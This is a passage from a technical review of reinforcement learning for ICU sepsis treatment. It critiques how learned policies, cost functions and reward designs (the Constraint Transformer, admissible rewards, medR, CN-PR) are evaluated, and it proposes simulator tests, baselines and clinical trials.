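All three methods favour the learned policy, by between 0.30 and 0.66, but their values for the clinicians' policy differ by a factor of two. Researchers can calculate that value directly by averaging the outcomes in the records, so at least one method is either badly biased or measuring return on a different scale. The three results also rely on the same patients and recorded readings, so a missing variable could bias all three in the same direction.

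A 2026 thesis, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, compared a policy that imitates clinicians with policies from two offline learning algorithms. All three sensibly gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures. But their scores from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation varied widely and had overlapping confidence intervals, so the best policy could not be identified.

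Research groups also use different estimators. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that the AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, while Raghu's and Peng's teams used different versions of the doubly robust method. *Position* also reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records, in which the performance of learning algorithms changed substantially with the estimator and the design of the problem. Under some combinations of estimator and reward, random treatment scored higher than reinforcement learning.

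### A fairer comparison on past records

A better test of the learned cost would keep the algorithm, patients and reward the same and change only the cost function. It would compare no cost, the hand-written cost, the GPT-4 cost, the learned cost and a cost that simply predicts death. If the death-predicting cost produced policies as good as those from the learned cost, the Constraint Transformer's more elaborate training would have added nothing.

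If the spread of 1.49 in the omega score is a standard deviation between training runs, and it is similar for every version, researchers would need to train each version about 29 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.10. More runs would show whether the gain was real, but the omega score would still favour low doses.

Luo and colleagues argue that studies should also include simple baselines, such as random treatment and ordinary supervised learning. For a policy whose vasopressor dose never exceeds 0.11, the most revealing baseline would be a constant dose of 0.1 for every patient with low blood pressure. The learned policy should outperform this rule, because the rule needs no machine learning and passes the same dose audit.

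The comparison should use survival as its main outcome, rather than the learned cost or the SOFA-based reward that the policy was trained on. Luo and colleagues, like Raghu's team, counted deaths in hospital. They also removed from the state a variable that recorded the fluid given in the same four hours, because it was part of the action they wanted to predict. With that variable included, a policy could match doctors' fluid doses by copying them from its input.

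Every off-policy estimate should also be reported with the number of patients who effectively contribute to it. Gottesman and colleagues recommend examining the distribution of weights and evaluating policies that do not differ too much from doctors' practice. They also suggest policies that give several treatments some probability instead of always choosing one. Such policies keep more patients in the calculation and could suit clinical use, because a doctor could choose between several options.

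If a learned policy has to stay close to doctors' practice, researchers can use past data only to propose a rarely tried treatment for a trial, not to recommend it.

### Changing one reading at a time

A policy can also score well on average and still respond in a clinically wrong way to a change in the patient. Ren and Liao (August 2026) therefore altered selected readings and compared the policies' new doses with what sepsis guidelines would suggest. In their lactate test, described in the first section, the imitation model reduced treatment as lactate rose, even though it had scored better on the usual measures than the model without past doses.

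| Measure | Imitation model | Model without past doses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against doctors' doses (lower is closer) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |

Another of their tests lowers blood pressure, either alone or with a rise in heart rate and lactate, as in worsening shock. A good policy should increase the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case. The model without past doses did so, while the imitation model responded almost identically to both. When Ren and Liao applied the models to MIMIC-IV without retraining, the imitation model gave less vasopressor when all three readings worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

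They also added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, assuming that the doses should hardly change. Averaged over five training runs, the imitation model's sensitivity was 0.060, compared with 0.032 for the other model. This test is less convincing because kidney function can reasonably influence how much fluid a patient gets. A policy that gave everyone the same dose would also get a perfect score.

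When researchers use the lactate test on the Constraint Transformer's policy, they should also report the dose itself and check that it reaches a useful level when the patient is in shock. The correlation measures only whether treatment rises with lactate, not by how much. A policy whose vasopressor dose rose only from 0.0010 to 0.0011 µg/kg/min could score +1.00, the best possible result.

Altered readings can also describe a patient who could not exist. Setting lactate very high while blood pressure, acidity and past doses stay the same may create a combination absent from the model's training data, so its response may be a poor guide to real care. Ren and Liao acknowledge that they assume such readings can be changed independently. Their lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each model, the one with the lowest error, so it is unclear how much the responses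 vary between runs.

These tests would also suit the Constraint Transformer's cost function, which may have learned from unlabelled comfort care in its expert data. A direct test would be to raise lactate while lowering the dose. The cost should rise, and if it fell, the function would have learned to favour withdrawing treatment.

### Simulated patients with known limits

Fang and colleagues did not test their cost function in a simulator with hidden limits. Such a test could use MedGym, the simulator by Wang and colleagues, and check the learned cost against its limits on lactate, oxygen saturation and vasopressor dose.

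Researchers could first train a policy to earn as much reward as possible without crossing these limits. The records of the simulated patients it treats would serve as the expert data. The Constraint Transformer would then learn a cost from those records without being given the limits. Researchers could compare the learned cost of windows that break a limit with that of equally severe windows that do not. Finally, they could train a new policy with the learned cost and count how often it crosses the true limits.

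This first version would be easier than real sepsis because the simulated experts would follow the rules perfectly and pursue the same reward that the program uses. Researchers could then make it harder by letting the experts break a limit in 5% of windows, hiding one reading from the program, or training the program with a different reward from the experts'. If the cost function failed after small changes, it would be unlikely to work on hospital records, where all three problems probably occur together.

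The same simulator could also test the measures used to judge policies. Researchers could run a range of policies, including one that never treats, and rank them by how the simulated patients fared. They could then calculate omega and the off-policy estimates from the simulated doctors' records alone and see which measure reproduced the true ranking. In Oberst and Sontag's simulation, three estimators gave high scores to a policy that performed badly, which suggests that this check is worth doing before relying on a new estimate.

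A simulator is useful only if its patients respond realistically. Wang and colleagues build each simulated patient from simplified equations of physiology and a neural network that corrects them, fitted to one real patient's record. The sepsis version tracks six readings and three treatments. One patient's record contains only a few different doses, so the predicted response to any other dose must depend heavily on the equations. Success in MedGym would show that the method can recover a limit under known conditions, but not that 0.11 µg/kg/min is enough for a real patient in shock.

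Other simulators offer less support for tracking safety over a whole course of treatment. According to the comparison by Wang and colleagues, EpiCare partly supports it, while ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench do not. Researchers could add safety limits to these simulators. Testing in more than one simulator would be sensible, because a cost function might succeed in MedGym by exploiting a regularity that exists only there.

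### From silent use to a clinical trial

Ren and Liao conclude that even a policy that passes their tests needs prospective clinical validation, in a study that follows new patients from the start. They point to VASST, a trial that compared two vasopressors in septic shock, where outcomes varied even though all patients received blood pressure support in line with guidelines. A policy can therefore respond to illness in the expected direction and still choose the wrong treatment for an individual patient.

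A cautious first step is to run the policy on current patients without showing its recommendations to staff. This would reveal whether laboratory results arrive in time, how the policy handles missing readings, and what it recommends for patients who need high doses. Intensive care doctors could review the cases where its recommendations differed most from the treatment given, while the details were fresh. The study should include other hospitals, because the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV data both come from one hospital in Boston.

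Silent use cannot show whether the policy saves lives, because every patient still receives the doctor's treatment. Estimating the outcome of the policy's doses would require the same off-policy methods as before, with the same uncertainty. Comparing the outcomes directly requires a trial in which some clinicians receive the recommendations and others do not.

Such a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in mortality among patients with septic shock from, say, 40% under usual care to 35% under the policy. Besides deaths, researchers should record how long patients spend with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, because monitoring only for excessive doses could make a policy look safe even if it gave patients too little vasopressor.

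## Deciding how complex the reward should be and what clinicians must do

Fang and colleagues argue that the reward for sepsis treatment can stay simple if a learned cost function penalises the dangers the reward omits. If they are right, clinicians no longer have to turn everything they want for a patient into one formula. But clinicians still have to choose the variables, the expert records and the cost limit, and review the finished policy, and a mistake in any of these steps can undo the benefit.

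### What a learned cost leaves to clinicians

A network cannot penalise a danger that its inputs do not reveal. If an intensive care doctor listed what she would check before changing a vasopressor dose, blood pressure would be near the top, but it is not among the variables that Yan and colleagues kept. Researchers can compare such a list with the columns in their database. Items with no column, such as a decision to move to comfort care, also matter because neither the reward nor the cost can account for them.

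Someone also has to decide whose care counts as expert. Treating every record as expert care, as Fang and colleagues apparently did, amounts to a clinical judgement that ordinary care is a safe standard.

The cost limit is harder for clinicians to set, because a learned cost has no natural unit. A doctor can debate whether one window in ten may have a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min, but not whether the total learned cost should stay below 10. Researchers could rank recorded stays by learned cost and show clinicians cases from across the ranking. They would then set the limit at the cost where clinicians start to find the care unacceptable. If the clinicians' judgments did not follow the ranking, the cost would not be measuring danger, and changing the limit would not fix that.

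Reviewing the policy is the last safeguard. Nobody could have predicted from the reward and the training method that Fang and colleagues' policy would never give more than 0.11 µg/kg/min, but a doctor who saw its recommendations for ten patients in severe shock would probably have noticed. Trajectory inspection gives clinicians an organised way to look for such problems.

Even the simple reward is still a source of error, because most methods that infer a constraint take the reward as given. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning, which does not require a known reward. Suppose two doctors have different priorities but both keep their expected cost under the limit. A policy that treats half of all patients like one doctor and half like the other has an expected cost equal to the average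 of theirs, so it also stays under the limit, whatever each doctor was trying to achieve.

The paper proves that this approach guarantees safety and that inferring only a reward cannot guarantee it. Its experiments used small simulated worlds and a driving task. In a hospital, clinicians would no longer have to agree on a reward, but they would have to confirm that the care used as an example was safe.

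### Keeping the cost separate or correcting the reward

Researchers who learn from clinicians' decisions could also put what they learn into the reward, by correcting the reward for each state and treatment until the clinicians' choices become the best ones. This is simpler to train than a separate cost, which involves three nested problems: finding a policy, adjusting the weight of the cost, and updating the cost itself. Correcting the reward combines the last two.

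Hugessen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this simplification did not harm performance. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what it gives up. They derived upper bounds on the number of samples *n* that each approach needs to reach an accuracy ε:

$$n_{\text{correction}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

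S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Õ omits logarithmic terms. Apart from constants, the bound for a separate cost is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

These figures compare worst-case limits, so they do not mean that a hospital needs 10,000 times as many patients. The analysis also assumes that the program can sample any treatment in any state, which hospital records do not allow. The reason for the difference still applies to hospitals. To learn a separate cost, the program must work out which of the treatments that experts avoided would have earned more reward than the ones they chose. The constant σ grows as the smallest of these differences in reward shrinks, and neighbouring vasopressor doses often have nearly equal estimated values.

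A separate cost is safer than a correction to the reward when conditions change, because other rewards can outweigh a correction, as they can any fixed penalty. Yue and colleagues prove that a cost transferred to a new setting preserves safety in the critical situations that both settings share, whereas differences in the reward or in how patients respond can cancel a correction. The guarantee covers only those shared situations, so a cost learned without any patients on dialysis doesn't protect such patients elsewhere. It also assumes that the original cost was right.

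A correction is therefore a reasonable choice for one hospital with few records and a settled reward. A separate cost function suits a team that expects to revise its reward or extend the project to other hospitals. This supports how Fang and colleagues divide the work between reward and cost, but not independently, because Guiliang Liu co-wrote both papers.

### Accepting only rewards that the records can test

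Researchers can restrict the choice of reward instead of adding a cost. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) calls a reward *admissible* if the policy it produces stays close to past practice and the records are sufficient to estimate that policy's value with confidence.

Their clinical case is deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator. The reward is a weighted sum of three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the machine, for having to put the breathing tube back, and for abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the machine. If V_b is the value of recorded care under a given set of weights, V is the estimated value of the learned policy and V_lb is a cautious lower estimate of V, the two tests are:

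$$\frac{V_b}{|1+\varepsilon|}\le V\le\frac{V_b}{|1-\varepsilon|},\qquad V_{lb}\ge(1-\Delta)\,V$$

The designer chooses the tolerances ε and Δ. Prasad and colleagues set both to 0.9 for the ventilator, which makes the limits loose. If recorded care has a value of 10, a policy can have any value between 5.3 and 100, and a policy valued at 50 needs a lower estimate of only 5. The inequalities assume positive totals, so the code presumably treats a sum of penalties differently.

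When proposed reward weights fail, an algorithm searches for the nearest ones that pass. Prasad and colleagues measured the benefit by the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the patients' importance weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The three invented patients in the previous section, with importance weights of 2, 0.5 and 0, have an effective sample size of about 1.5.

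| Proposed reward | Effective patients before | Adjusted weights: duration, tube put back, vital signs | Effective patients after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 2.0 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 13.3 |
| Tube put back only | 24.6 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 32.7 |
| Vital signs only | 113.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 119.1 |
| Equal weights | 79.9 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 95.6 |

The method improved every case, but the effective sample stayed small compared with the 3,883 admissions set aside for testing. Clinicians also need to check the adjusted weights. In the third row, the weight on putting the tube back is negative, so the reward slightly favours a failed attempt to remove it. No doctor would have chosen that weight, although it is small and probably harmless.

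The method also favours rewards that match clinicians' existing habits. Admissible weights clustered around a heavy penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to be too cautious about removing ventilation, which lengthens stays. Records from cautious doctors contain few early removals, so a reward that encourages early removal is likely to fail the tests even if patients would benefit. The study also used only patients who were successfully discharged, so its records contain no hospital deaths that could show when caution was justified.

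Better evidence comes from a simulated HIV treatment task, where Prasad and colleagues knew the true reward. The algorithm started with three weights of equal size and reached 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32, ignoring signs, compared with true values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. It can therefore correct a flawed first guess, at least when the recorded decisions come from someone pursuing the right goal reasonably well.

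In the version published in 2020, Prasad and colleagues describe the first test as a limit on how far a policy's performance may deviate from past behaviour. This does not directly limit treatment, because two policies can earn the same total reward while treating individual patients very differently, so an admissible reward still needs a dose audit.

### Letting a language model write the reward

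*medR* makes the reward more detailed and gives most of the work to a language model. The model receives statistics on each recorded variable, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with each treatment. It then picks seven variables and gives a one-sentence reason for each. The researchers repeat this step and keep the variables that appear in at least 60% of the runs. Clinicians then check the variables and the reasons.

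The model next writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code. The researchers choose among them with three scores calculated from recorded patients. These favour rewards that rise with survival and stable SOFA scores, fall when measurements are out of date, and rise when patients improve with little treatment. Each candidate has the form:

$$r=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)-\lambda\,C(a)$$

The potential Φ measures how healthy the patient's readings are and shrinks over time to discourage long stays. C is a penalty that grows with the dose, and λ is its weight. There is no separate reward for survival.

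Over a stay, the potential terms cancel except at the start and end, as in potential-based shaping, while the drug penalty adds up every hour. This difference matters in the sample sepsis reward, whose potential lies between 0 and 1 and halves every 48 hours. The lowest vasopressor level subtracts about 0.06 an hour, and the highest subtracts 0.25.

Suppose a patient ends a 72-hour stay either in good condition, with a potential of 0.8 before shrinkage, or in poor condition, with a potential of 0.3. Shrinkage and discounting at 0.99 an hour reduce these to 0.14 and 0.05. The difference of 0.09 is less than the penalty for using the lowest vasopressor level for the first two hours of the stay. Maximising this reward without other restrictions would therefore strongly favour withholding the drug.

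The training algorithm reduces this danger because it chooses only among treatments that clinicians commonly gave. The reward actually used may also have differed from the printed sample, which could not run because it uses a value it never calculates. Still, the clinicians checked the variables but not the size of the drug penalty, which is the most worrying choice.

The model is instructed to exclude direct stand-ins for treatment, but the final sepsis list still includes the SOFA score, which rises with the vasopressor dose. The reward can therefore penalise the same drug twice.

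The main results are gains over clinicians of 77.3% in sepsis, 66.7% in ventilation and 60.3% in dialysis for patients whose kidneys have failed. These percentages are reductions in a negative score, estimated with weighted importance sampling, whose weaknesses the previous section described. The table also includes the best hand-written reward for each task.

| Task | Clinicians | Best hand-written reward | *medR* | Gain, hand-written | Gain, *medR* |
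|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.50 | −13.12 | −12.37 | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Ventilation | −56.94 | −24.30 | −18.96 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Dialysis | −87.61 | −34.95 | −34.73 | 60.1% | 60.3% |

In sepsis, the best hand-written reward used SOFA alone and did almost as well as *medR*, with overlapping confidence intervals. In dialysis, the best hand-written reward was a plain reward for survival, and its results differed negligibly from those of *medR*. The more elaborate *medR* was clearly better only in ventilation.

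The scores come from another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. This is fairer than scoring each policy with its own reward, but it does not measure deaths. In sepsis, a policy trained with a survival-only reward scored just 17% higher than clinicians, and *medR* treats this as evidence against such rewards. But if the scoring reward consists mainly of vital signs and laboratory results, it will favour any policy trained on similar measurements, whether or not more patients would live.

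### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

Doctors already assess each patient's course in a discharge summary. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) use these summaries to train a reward, a method they call Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

A language model reads each summary and scores the patient's course from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a sudden death that better care might have prevented, and 2 means a death after a long or irreversible decline. Survivors get 3 for severe lasting harm, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for good recovery. The model also rates how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1.

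The program then compares pairs of patients. It trains a network to give each treatment in each state a reward, so that the patient with the better score gets the higher total R. The probability that patient *i* had the better course is:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Each pair's weight is the gap between its scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair scored 5 and 2 with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16. A pair scored 5 and 4 with ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 0.25, so vague summaries and small differences have little influence.

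Three clinicians, all co-authors, each scored 150 summaries, which would take 75 hours in total at ten minutes a summary. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72.2% of the time, while two clinicians agreed exactly 73.6% of the time. Scores were within one point of each other 98.9% of the time between the model and a clinician, and 99.8% between two clinicians. On relevance, exact agreement was 48.7% between the model and a clinician, and 51.8% between two clinicians.

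The model scored summaries about as consistently as doctors do. Part of the task is easy, because the scale places every survivor above every patient who died and the summary records whether the patient survived. Agreement also does not mean the scores measure good treatment. A patient who recovered despite a serious mistake can still get a 5, and doctors who know the outcome may describe the same decision more favourably when the patient lived.

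Summaries contain information that the usual variables lack, such as a decision to stop escalating care. But each summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the policy controls treatment for at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, so a complication in the second week can lower the reward for doses given on the first day.

Tan and colleagues trained policies with the same algorithm on the same 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays, changing only the reward. They measured how much each policy's recommendations differed from the doctors' treatment and related that difference to the patient's outcome. They adjusted for age, SOFA, lactate, other illnesses and two more measures of severity. The table shows the change in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference.

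| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of dying in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 | × 0.99 |
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolves | +7.8 | +5.4 | +5.1 | +6.5 | −4.2 |

The learned reward did better than NEWS2 on survival but no better than the two simpler rewards. It had the strongest link with recovery. Tan and colleagues found the same general pattern when they retrained the policies on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. But the gap in support-free days between CN-PR and the survival-only policy shrank from 0.22 to 0.07 there, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

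The recovery results probably share omega's bias towards low doses. Patients who stay on vasopressors longer have fewer support-free days by definition, and shock cannot count as resolved while a patient is still receiving them, so a policy that never gives vasopressors could score very well on both measures.

The random policy is a warning of this kind. Tan and colleagues call its associations weak or inconsistent, but they found a statistically significant link between disagreement with it and shock resolving 4.2 hours sooner. This is probably because random doses average out in the middle of the scale, so they are further from no treatment, which milder patients receive, than from a moderate dose. Adjusting for severity evidently did not remove this effect.

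Other evidence suggests that CN-PR learned more than a preference for light treatment. Tan and colleagues varied the doses while grouping patients by severity, which is close to the direct test that the Constraint Transformer still needs. The reward penalised higher doses in patients with SOFA scores below 5 and favoured moderate over minimal treatment in those with scores above 15. That is clinically sensible, but it does not show that any patient would benefit.

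The learned reward's correlation with where patients went after discharge was 0.59, compared with about 0.41 for the other rewards. The comparison is partly circular because the language model was given the discharge destination when it scored the summaries.

### Publishing the reward and choosing how much to add

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argued in a 2025 workshop paper, *Reward the Reward Designer*, that the field should benchmark reward designs and publish them as research in their own right. Errors in published rewards are a strong reason to do this. Several papers print a reward with a reversed sign or a term that is always zero, and other papers have reused such formulas. Reviewers who concentrate on the algorithm can easily miss these errors.

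A useful benchmark could start with a few dozen invented patients, ranked once by a panel of intensive care doctors. Many projects could then use the same ranking, with each group calculating its reward for every patient and publishing any disagreements with the doctors alongside its code. The benchmark should also include retraining each policy with slightly different reward weights. *medR* cites work by Roggeveen and colleagues in which small changes in weights altered the policy profoundly, while Yu and colleagues found that very different weights matched clinicians' sedative doses about equally well. The policy would still need a separate review, because a good score on known cases could hide a danger that the panel did not consider.

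The comparisons so far give little reason to start with a complicated reward for sepsis. A plain SOFA reward nearly matched *medR*, and a survival-only reward matched CN-PR on deaths. More detail is worth adding when clinicians care about something the simple reward leaves out, such as the quality of recovery, or when an audit finds a fault that a written limit cannot fix. Simple rewards also make better use of clinicians' time, because a doctor can check three weights against an example but cannot interpret the weights of a neural network.

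The table sets out the choices, assuming that clinicians review the finished policy in every case.

| Approach | Clinicians' other work | Data needed | What it can miss | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-only reward | Decide which deaths count | Outcomes of many patients | Poor recovery among survivors | Survivors leave with lasting organ failure |
| SOFA and lactate reward | Choose measurements and weights | Regular scores and laboratory results | Dangers outside the scores, and swings that cancel out | Invented patients rank in the wrong order |
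| Simple reward with a written cost | List dangers and thresholds | Doses and readings for each rule | Dangers that nobody listed | Doses sit just below a threshold, or the policy withholds treatment |
| Simple reward with a learned cost | Select expert records and set the limit | Many records of safe care | Mistakes common among doctors | The cost ignores changes in dose, or doses stay in a narrow range |
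| Corrected reward, as analysed by Yue and colleagues | Select expert records | Expert records and a known reward | Dangers that reappear in a new setting | Unsafe doses return when the reward or hospital changes |
| Admissible rewards of Prasad and colleagues | Propose penalties, weights and tolerances | Past care that resembles the new policy | Better treatments that doctors rarely tried | A weight has the wrong sign, or the reward drifts back to old habits |
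| *medR* | Check the variables and the reasons for them | Outcomes and statistics on each variable | Errors in the code and in the size of penalties | In a worked example, the drug penalty exceeds the gain from recovery |
| CN-PR, by Tan and colleagues | Score a sample of summaries | Discharge summaries linked to records | Poor care that happened to end well | Stays with obvious mistakes get high scores |
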